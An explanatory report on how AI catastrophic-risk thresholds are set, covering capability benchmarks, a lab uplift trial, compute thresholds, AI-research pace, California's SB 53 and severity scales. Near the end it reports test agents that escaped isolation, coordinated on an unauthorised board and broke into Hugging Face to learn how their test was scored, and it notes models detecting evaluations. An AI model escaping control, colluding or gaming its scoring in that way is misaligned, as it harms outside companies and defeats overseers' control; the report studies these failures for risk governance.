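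Scores rose quickly on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind SaferAI's cyber models of December 2025. Cybench consists of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. By July 2026 the best scores had reached about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* excluded the benchmark. Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's three tests to the alternatives, with the following results.

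| Candidate indicator | Best result reported in July 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | about 93% | Excluded as saturated |
| BountyBench | at most 5 of 47 tasks at the first attempt | Secondary indicator |
| CyberGym, full set of 1,507 tasks | about 20% | Possible indicator |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network | 22 steps on average | Main indicator for cyberattack |
| Long written questions on biological threats | at or near the maximum | Excluded as saturated |
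| Virology Capabilities Test | about 52%, against 22% for human experts | Main indicator for practical laboratory knowledge |

The simulated network attack replaced Cybench and is a better stand-in because it tests a whole intrusion rather than isolated puzzles, but it may not stay useful for long either. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack in ten attempts. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished six times out of ten. If a later model finishes every time, the test will no longer distinguish it from stronger models.

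The virology test can still distinguish between AI models, which have scored far above human experts without reaching the maximum, but it's much less clear what the differences in score mean. An expert can say what a criminal could do with a competent virologist's help, but nobody has met a person who knows more than twice as much as the experts, so a rise from 50% to 80% would be very hard to convert into a probability of attack.

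### A trial in the laboratory

The randomised trial of 153 novices described earlier is the best available test of whether an AI model's ability turns into ability in the person using it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only training was in safety, plus a short course on using AI. The core sequence of tasks was to keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, and produce a virus that causes no known disease. Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the sequence.

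There were too few successes for the headline result to show much about AI's effect. The result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more completions than they got. They calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results, however, suggest that AI helped. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modeller who multiplied the probability of one step in a risk model by 1.4 would raise expected harm by 40%. Using the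 ends of the range instead would lower it by 26% or raise it by 162%.

Tests on a computer showed a much larger effect. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. AI working alone often did better than novices using it. The tasks differed, so the two multipliers aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that novices achieve less with a model than it can do alone, and less still when they have to apply its help in a laboratory.

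The experts forecast that the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold if AI matched the best virologists on a test, which OpenAI's o3 model has since done. People in the laboratory trial could use o3 with its safety filters switched off, but any benefit was too small for the trial to confirm. The trial shows that a test score alone isn't enough to establish a fivefold rise in risk. It doesn't refute the forecast, which also covered trained people and possible future uses of AI.

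Much of the ability that AI models show on benchmarks didn't carry over to novices. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write the benchmark questions and use the right technical terms, while a novice doesn't know what to ask and can't recognise a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette. Some participants may have used AI badly (40% never uploaded an image), but heavier users did no better at growing cells.

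*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a later analysis of the participants' conversations with AI, which found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. In its illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

The distinction greatly affects how long the reassurance lasts. If the main barrier is a lack of hands-on skill, better advice will help only a little. If it was bad advice, newer models may already have removed much of that barrier, and the 5.2% figure may be out of date. Correct advice is also only a proxy for a completed virus, and measuring how much it helps would require a new trial. Such a trial takes months, during which developers release more models. SaferAI chose benchmarks because of this delay, which has no good solution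 at present.

### Thresholds of ability

A company can also use test results without converting them into probabilities. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards whether or not harm has occurred. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattack, for example, covers a model that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind defines its threshold partly by harm, requiring "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model that only vetted security companies can use might reach OpenAI's level but add too little expected harm to reach Google DeepMind's.

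Capability thresholds are easier to apply than estimates of harm, but a company must first have set one. In April 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its High level for cyber capability and introduced the corresponding safeguards. GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum to remove such differences. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the simulated attack at all. They argue that this boundary is harder to dispute than one such as a 5% success rate, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. They also say the threshold would stand even if their dollar estimates were wrong. For the same reason, evidence about actual damage would not change the threshold.

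They state the rule cautiously, in terms of the lower end of a confidence interval. But with the kind of interval they specify, the lower end rises above zero as soon as a model succeeds once, so the rule requires only one success in the planned number of attempts. One success does prove that a model can complete the attack, but a capable model can also fail every attempt. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.95¹⁰), and it would then be judged safe even though criminals could run it thousands of times. With 60 attempts, the chance of missing it would drop to about 5%.

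Thresholds defined in words rather than by tests have a different weakness, which is that the company applying them can decide what the words mean. Anthropic's policy sets an upper threshold for models that "significantly help" skilled teams create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that many existing models already give significant help if the phrase is read literally. It thought the literal reading was a poor guide to the danger it had in mind, judged that its new model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold if the company can set aside its literal meaning.

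### Training compute

A developer can measure a model's abilities only after training it, and only by careful testing. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is available earlier and can be understood without expertise in biology or hacking. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and so applies additional rules to it. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53*.

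A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

Regulators like compute as a measure because a company has to plan and pay for it, and so knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The figure needs no interpretation, and large amounts are so expensive that the rules apply to a few rich companies rather than to students and small firms. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe compute as the common first measure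 for identifying models that need closer scrutiny, but add that there is no standard way to measure it.

Neither law bases its compute threshold on an estimate of deaths or damage, and compute is becoming a less reliable guide to ability, partly because training methods are improving. Anthropic has used a round figure of a threefold gain in efficiency each year to illustrate this progress. At that rate, training that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A model as dangerous as one that California regulates now would then fall outside the law because training it would take a tenth of the compute.

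Some capable models already fall below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold, yet V3 performed close to the best models of its day. Newer models also don't always take more compute to train. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year.

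Thresholds on training compute also don't count the compute a model uses when it works on a problem. In the simulated network attack, a tenfold increase in the amount of text the models could generate improved their performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, though their training compute hadn't changed. A criminal with a large budget can therefore get more out of a model than its training compute suggests, and a model just under the threshold may outperform one just over it if it has more time to work on a problem.

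In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to track, because better data, better training methods and extra computation at the time of use can all make a model more capable without increasing its training compute. She recommends that regulators adjust thresholds as the technology changes and combine compute with other indicators of risk.

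In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute works well as a first filter, which regulators and companies can use to choose which models to examine more carefully with other methods. They accept that compute is a crude indicator of risk and shouldn't determine which safeguards a model needs.

Neither side thinks compute measures harm, but they disagree about how much danger comes from models below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler's argument is strongest for unfamiliar dangers, because the first model with a new capability will usually be among the largest of its time, and people have a chance to study the danger and prepare before small models can do the same. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since companies can repair the flaws that the first models find. It's less convincing for biological weapons, because a virus remains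 just as deadly when it becomes cheaper to make, and defences such as vaccine factories take years to build.

Lowering the threshold every year would catch the smaller models, but it would also catch more and more harmless ones, and the rules would lose the advantage of applying to few companies. Adjusting the threshold is easier in Europe than in California. The European Commission can change its threshold itself and can also apply the rules to particular models below it. In California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a state department can recommend new definitions, but the Legislature has to adopt them.

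### The pace of AI research

Some developers also watch for AI that speeds up AI development. This stand-in is further from human harm than any other. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common threshold that a company crosses if one of its models causes AI progress to run at five or more times the normal rate for at least three months. The definition does not include deaths, money or loss of control.

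Anterola and colleagues deliberately leave harm out because they think the effects of automated research can't yet be modelled, since nothing like it has happened before. They worry that faster progress could outpace defences against misuse and give people less time to understand each new model. The threshold therefore measures how quickly other risks might grow, but not their size.

They derived the number from what companies had already accepted. OpenAI's policy describes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's describes a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have done, where the automation of research is a plausible main cause. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". Anterola and colleagues show that the two numerical tests can imply the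 same gain:

additional progress = (speed relative to normal − 1) × duration

A year at twice the normal speed adds one year's worth of progress, (2 − 1) × 1, and so do three months at five times the normal speed, (5 − 1) × 0.25.

The equivalence holds for those two cases but not in general. A company that worked at four times the normal speed for a whole year would gain three additional years of progress, three times as much as in either case, yet it would pass Anthropic's test because it never reached the fivefold threshold. The proposal is bound to be lenient because it is meant as a minimum that every company could accept. But a test that permits a larger gain and forbids a smaller one is a poor guide to danger. Limiting the additional progress itself would avoid this problem.

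Anterola and colleagues apply their test using an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year. Earlier Claude models had improved by about 16 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. If that pace lasted a full year, it would meet the numerical part of Anthropic's test, but Anthropic would also have to judge whether automation was the cause.

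A company could cross or avoid the threshold by changing its release date. A gain of 30 points in 134 days would be almost exactly five times the earlier rate. If the company held the finished model back for another three months, the same gain would take 225 days, and the apparent rate would fall to about three times the earlier one. Anterola and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that auditors may need to examine models before release. The test is also late by design, because it measures progress the company made before the new model could help. The full effect of that model shows up only in its successors.

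The index also can't show whether progress sped up because research was automated or for another reason, such as a company buying more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that rapid progress could justify more safety measures whatever the reason, which is fair, since defenders have less time to prepare. But the argument also applies to a company that speeds up and restricts its models to careful users, while another advances at the normal pace and lets anyone download its models. Only the first company would cross the pace threshold, even if the second caused all the harm.

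### When the stand-in becomes the target

Critics say that researchers who measure capability, compute and speed will eventually forget the people they set out to protect. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and argue that a narrow focus on advanced abilities draws attention away from harms that AI systems already cause or that build up slowly, such as large-scale discrimination or the decline of democratic norms. These harms don't require very capable models. A simple program that screens job applications could treat millions of people unfairly without coming near any of the thresholds described here.

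The usual reply is that a stand-in such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is meant only to trigger a proper assessment, not to measure harm. Parts of California's law support this. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a basic transparency report before release. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in it and explain how they manage those risks, including risks from using the models internally. Anterola and colleagues likewise say that their cyber threshold should not decide on its own whether a company may release a model.

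Using a stand-in only to trigger a careful assessment deals with false alarms but not with missed dangers. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous, and a compute threshold picks out 30 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. A careful assessment can clear the 15 harmless models at a modest cost, but it will miss the other five dangerous models because nobody assesses them. The trigger therefore decides which harms count, at least for models that don't set it off.

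The reply also assumes that the fuller assessment will eventually estimate harm to people, and it may not. A company can cross a compute threshold, test the model's abilities, compare the results with a capability threshold, and add safeguards until it judges the ability to be under control. Each step would be reasonable, but no one would have estimated how many people might be hurt. The problem is worse for automated research, because Anterola and colleagues themselves believe no one can yet build the model of harm that a fuller assessment would need.

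Pressure to stay under a threshold makes the problem worse. A nuclear plant operator who lowers the true core damage frequency has made people safer, because core damage is one of the causes of the harm, but a developer who lowers a test score may not have. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would help, whereas training it to refuse the particular questions in the test would lower the score by as much and leave a determined attacker with nearly the same tool. Newer models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Anterola and colleagues note that this could explain why one Claude model appeared slightly less useful than its predecessor in a biology trial.

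Regulators still need stand-ins for harm. A rule that waited for casualties would come too late for the worst cases, and a rule based on expected deaths from biological attack would rest on guesses that differ by factors of hundreds. But a regulator could test whether a threshold works by fully assessing a random sample of the models that fall below it. If 50 such models all proved harmless, that would be decent evidence that dangerous models are uncommon below the threshold, though with a sample of that size as many as 6% could still be dangerous. If several proved dangerous, the regulator would learn that the threshold was in the wrong place without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

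## Casualty and damage thresholds in law and company policy

Regulators can use a compute threshold or a test score to decide which AI models to examine, but someone still has to specify which disasters to look for. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines these disasters partly by a number of casualties and a sum of money. The rest of the definition excludes many disasters that would exceed those figures.

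### What California counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

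- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so an attack that killed one person and seriously injured 50 would qualify, while one that killed 50 and seriously injured no one would not. Casualties cannot make up for a shortfall in damage, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

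Official summaries often leave out the injured. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), for example, describes catastrophic risks as events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would fall outside that summary but inside the law. The Act does not define "serious injury", and the definition could determine whether an attack counts. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and severely injured roughly 50 more, so it would probably exceed a threshold of 50 but not one of 100. Nearly 1,000 others had temporary vision problems, and if those injuries counted as serious, the attack would exceed both thresholds.

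Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen designs and destroyed data could both count, but a fall in share value does not. If an attack destroyed $300 million of data and took $5 billion off the victim's market value, the damage under SB 53 would be $300 million. It is less clear whether lost revenue counts, because the definition refers to property rather than economic loss in general. The $500 billion estimate of existing cybercrime leaves out stolen intellectual property but includes spending on defence, which can hardly count as property damage. A modeller therefore can't compare a figure for "cybercrime damage" directly with the legal threshold.

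Requiring a material contribution sets a lower bar than requiring uplift. Suppose terrorists would have seriously injured 45 people without AI, and they injure 60 with a model's help. The uplift is 15 people, but California's law counts all 60 as long as the help was material. The law does make one comparison with a world without AI, by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore treat information in a textbook as part of the baseline, but can't do the same with information from a rival's chatbot.

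The list of conduct creates the largest gap between the law and the risk models. The main models of AI-aided cyberattack estimate the damage done by people who use AI as a tool. If a gang directed an AI model through every stage of an attack that destroyed $3 billion of property, the second item on the list would not cover it, because the gang was supervising the model. For biological and similar weapons, however, the list also covers expert-level advice to a human attacker.

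The list also excludes accidents. The 2026 expert panel's 62% forecast of a serious AI disaster by 2050 uses almost the same casualty figure as California, but respondents often expected the disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If an AI system shut down a power grid by mistake and 60 people died, the panel's question would resolve as "yes", but the event would probably not count under SB 53, because a malfunction is neither one of the listed crimes nor an escape from control. Respondents also mentioned military systems, and the law excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The 62% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of a catastrophe as California defines it.

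SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. They face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. The casualty and damage figures determine which disasters the framework must cover. The law does not prohibit companies from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and each company sets its own capability thresholds and decides how much risk to accept.

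### Where the figures came from

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 version, which specified a dollar amount of damage but no number of casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill that year, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how people would use them. The definition then changed twice more.

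| Version | People | Money | AI's part in a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | "Mass casualties" from a weapon, with no number | At least $500 million | Makes damage through attacks on critical infrastructure much easier to cause |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Carries out an attack or assists with one |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Carries out an attack with no meaningful human oversight |

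SB 1047 also covered "other comparably severe threats" to public safety, so its list of harms was open-ended. It required a form of uplift, meaning that the harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without access to the model.

The legislative record contains little explanation for the numbers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, states that the "high threshold" ensures that the bill captures "only the most dire situations". That is a reason to choose a high number, but not to choose 100 people over 50 or 500. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025), lists changes that the bill's supporters had accepted to address opponents' concerns. Nearly all of these changes narrowed the bill, but lowering the casualty figure to 50 widened it, and the committee does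 not explain why this was done.

New York took its threshold of 50 people from California. Its legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a similar law, with a threshold of 100, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes the two definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. She adds that New York dropped earlier wording that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in causing it. Because New York copied California's figure, the two states' agreement is weak evidence that 50 is the right number.

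The change from 100 to 50 matters more for some types of disaster than for others. If incidents with twice as many victims are half as common, halving the threshold doubles the number that qualify. That pattern could roughly hold for chemical attacks or sabotage. The lower threshold would make almost no difference for an engineered epidemic, which would probably either fail to spread or harm far more than 100 people.

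The figures may also stay in place for a long time. Each year the state must review the law's definitions of which models and companies it covers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The $1 billion damage threshold also isn't adjusted for inflation. With inflation of 3% a year, it would fall by about a quarter in real terms over ten years, to $744 million in today's dollars, without a vote to lower it.

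### A year of small crimes and one large incident

The July 2025 draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted law keeps only the single incident. If a criminal group ran AI agents that stole $10,000 from each of 150,000 people without human supervision, the losses would total $1.5 billion. A prosecutor could have called this one scheme under the draft and added up the losses. Under the enacted law, each theft looks like a separate incident with a loss of $10,000. The law does not define "incident", so a court might still treat a closely coordinated operation as a single one. A worm that destroyed data at thousands of companies in one day would be much easier to treat as a single incident.

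Risk models usually report a yearly total, which answers a different question. If xᵢ is the damage from each of a year's n incidents, then

annual damage = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

while the law's damage test depends on the largest of them:

largest incident = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The total damage in a year can pass $1 billion even if every incident is small, as with the thefts above. Expected yearly damage can also be far below $1 billion when a single possible incident would far exceed it. Suppose an AI model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that destroys $50 billion of property. The expected damage is $5 million a year, but the attack would cause damage 50 times the legal limit.

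*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates $67.9 billion a year in added cybercrime, almost all from attacks that would each cost less than $1 billion. Even a successful attack on a large company costs only 0.4% of the legal limit. Only some elite attacks could exceed $1 billion in one incident, and elite attacks together contribute less than 0.4% of the estimated total.

The same inputs can give a rough answer to the legal question. The calculation starts with 12 national-scale attacks a year, each costing $10 billion if it succeeds. It assumes that AI increases elite attack attempts in general by 2–5%, and that 0.1–1% of the added attempts succeed. At the low end of both ranges, AI adds 12 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00024 successful national-scale attacks a year, or about one every 4,200 years. At the high end, it adds 12 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.006 a year, or about one every 170 years. A company could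 therefore use the same assumptions to report either $67.9 billion in added harm every year or a chance of well under 1% a year that AI adds a $10 billion attack. The second figure is closer to the legal test, though even some of those attacks would not count if people supervised the AI.

Counting single incidents makes sense because a state agency can investigate one event and decide what caused it, whereas nobody could identify AI's part in millions of thefts. Ordinary fraud also has its own laws and police. But a modeller who uses the legal definition as an outcome metric would leave out the type of damage that makes up nearly all of the $67.9 billion.

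### Company definitions and the European code

OpenAI uses much higher figures. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous AI abilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 300 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under California law but fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The framework that SB 53 requires from the company must still address catastrophic risk as the law defines it. OpenAI's definition may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules.

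Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, used almost the same figures to illustrate a catastrophe. Its current policy sets the upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons at weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. If the comparison is with COVID-19, which caused more than seven million reported deaths, this threshold is over 100,000 times California's.

Google DeepMind refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but does not define "severe scale". The phrase is also ambiguous, because "severe scale" could describe either the harm that might occur or the expected harm, which is an average over possible outcomes. For example, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is 100 expected deaths, so whether it counts as severe could depend on which number is used.

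This has already caused difficulty for outsiders. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In April 2026, external reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case had to write their own definition of severe harm before they could assess the argument. Suppose the evidence in such a case rules out incidents with 2,000 deaths but not incidents with 200. Reviewers using OpenAI's definition would accept the argument, and reviewers using California's would reject it, even if they agreed about what the model could do.

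A definition of severe harm is only part of a risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company will accept. A complete numerical statement would give the size of the harm, its maximum probability, the period and the baseline. For example, a company might promise that releasing a model will add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills over 1,000 people. No AI company states its tolerance fully in numbers. OpenAI and SB 53 both give a size of harm without a probability, and SB 53 puts no figure on a "material" risk. A regulator can specify both, as in the aviation rule of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

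Companies have a reasonable excuse for not stating a maximum acceptable probability. Estimates of biological risk differ by factors of hundreds, so a company that promised to keep its risk below 1 in 10,000 could probably find a model that put it below that limit. But without a stated limit, no one can use even a good estimate to show that a company has accepted too much risk.

The European Union's code of practice takes its concept of systemic risk from the AI Act, which refers to significant effects on the European market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code sets no casualty figure, but it names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Developers set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, which they can express as levels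 of AI ability.

The European code covers harms that California's SB 53 leaves out. If someone used an AI model to manipulate millions of voters, the code could treat this as a systemic risk even if nobody was hurt and no property was lost, but SB 53 would not count it. However, two developers can follow the code and still define unacceptable risk very differently. California's threshold of 50 casualties may be arbitrary, but anyone can check whether an incident exceeds it.

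### The duty to report incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these are not the same as catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk concerns harm that might happen, and developers have to plan for it in advance. A critical safety incident is something that has happened, often with far less harm. The law has four categories:

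- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

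One injured person is enough for the first and third categories, and the fourth requires no injury. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Gluck, New York uses the same categories but allows only 72 hours for ordinary reports, starting when the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

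The July 2025 draft would also have required reports of any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and of any loss of control that damaged property. Gluck's comparison still lists loss of property under loss of control in SB 53, but the enacted text does not include it. If thieves copied a model's weights today and had not yet harmed anyone, the first category would not apply. The state might then not learn of the theft until the thieves used the model, even though the rule is meant to provide early warning.

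These reports probably won't provide the data on harm that risk modellers lack, because the law does not require an estimate of casualties or damage. A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The individual reports are also exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, from which modellers may learn how many incidents occurred but not how much harm any of them caused.

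### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored.

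If the agents ran on a model above the compute threshold, the intrusion meets most of California's definition. It was a cyberattack. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, which suggests that nobody was meaningfully supervising them. The agents also appear to have evaded their developer's control. Hundreds of them attacked one company over three days, so the attack was plausibly a single incident.

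The intrusion would still count as a catastrophe only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed or damaged more than $1 billion of property. METR's account describes agents trying to understand a scoring system, which is far less serious than destruction on that scale. A fall in Hugging Face's company value would not count toward the $1 billion, because the law excludes losses of equity.

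But the law defines a catastrophic *risk*, and an attack that does little damage can still be evidence of one. If hundreds of agents can leave a test and break into an outside company together, it is foreseeable that similar agents could break into a hospital network or a water utility. Modelers of catastrophic risk should therefore not just count the small loss in July. They should use the intrusion to raise their estimate of how often agents escape control, and then estimate how much harm agents could do at a more vulnerable target.

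It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion under SB 53. If nobody was hurt, only the fourth category could apply. The agents got around their isolation, but a lawyer could dispute whether they *deceived* OpenAI, as that category requires. The category also excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The test was meant to measure hacking, and presumably not whether agents would deceive their developer, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. If the category does cover the intrusion, OpenAI had 15 days from 20 July to report it, until 4 August.

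The July 2025 draft made any loss of control reportable if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount, so a modest loss at Hugging Face would have been enough. Under the enacted law, the duty to report one of the most serious known failures of control over AI agents depends on whether the agents' behaviour counts as deception.

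## Putting different harms on one severity scale

A modeller who wants to know whether AI-aided fraud is a bigger risk than an AI-aided epidemic has to decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death. California's legislators didn't have to decide this, because they wrote separate tests for casualties and property damage. Modellers usually use a severity scale, a table that describes each kind of harm at several levels, such as from negligible to catastrophic. If the table puts 1,000 deaths and a $10 billion loss at the same level, everyone who uses it treats them as about equally bad.

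The descriptions that define each severity level are called anchors, and whoever writes them makes most of the value judgements, such as how political harms compare with financial losses. Experts who later fill in a survey rely on those judgements, though they may believe they are only estimating probabilities.

### Six levels that start from deaths

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) built an unusually explicit severity scale in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They adapted a method from nuclear power and aerospace into a workbook in which assessors describe ways an AI system could cause harm and rate the severity and likelihood of each. The table shows part of the scale, and each number is the minimum for its level.

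| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Environmental damage | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | Loss of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | Major oil spill in a sensitive marine area | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Major industrial accident with widespread effects | Hurricane Katrina |
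| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | Rapid ice-sheet collapse | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | Runaway climate change | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn enough to live | Collapse of the global ecosystem | A third world war |

Wisakanto and colleagues started with the deaths. They took the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and multiplied successive terms from the eighth onwards (21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on):

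top of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

Before rounding, level 1 therefore ends at 21 deaths, level 2 at 21 × 34 = 714, level 3 at 39,270, level 4 at about 3.5 million and level 5 at about 503 million. The ratio between one limit and the next grows with each level. They wanted this because the effects of AI can cascade through society and reach very different scales. But they chose the starting point to give practical ranges, and the sequence isn't based on data about AI. For level 6 the formula gives 117 billion deaths, about 14 times the number of people alive.

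They then translated the deaths into equally bad amounts of other harms. At most severity levels the rate is $10 million per death, and at the first four levels it is about 300 people out of work per death. Together, these rates value a year of unemployment at roughly $33,000 per person. Because the rates are explicit, readers can judge whether any of them is too high or too low.

Three entries don't fit the pattern. At level 4 the threshold is $40 billion, or $1 million per death, where the earlier rate of $10 million would give $400 billion. At level 5 the number of people out of work drops from 12 million to 15,000, where the earlier pattern would give about a billion. Both look like misprints. Wisakanto and colleagues list Hurricane Katrina, which did roughly $125 billion of damage, at level 3, but the printed threshold would put it at level 4, which suggests that the dollar figure is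 wrong. The third entry, $400 trillion at level 6, may be deliberate, because $10 million per death would give a threshold of $5,000 trillion, far more than everything people own.

An assessor would probably notice that the printed scale gives 20,000 lost jobs the same severity as the Second World War. The error in the dollar figures is much easier to miss, and it would move a $100 billion cyberattack from "severe" to "devastating".

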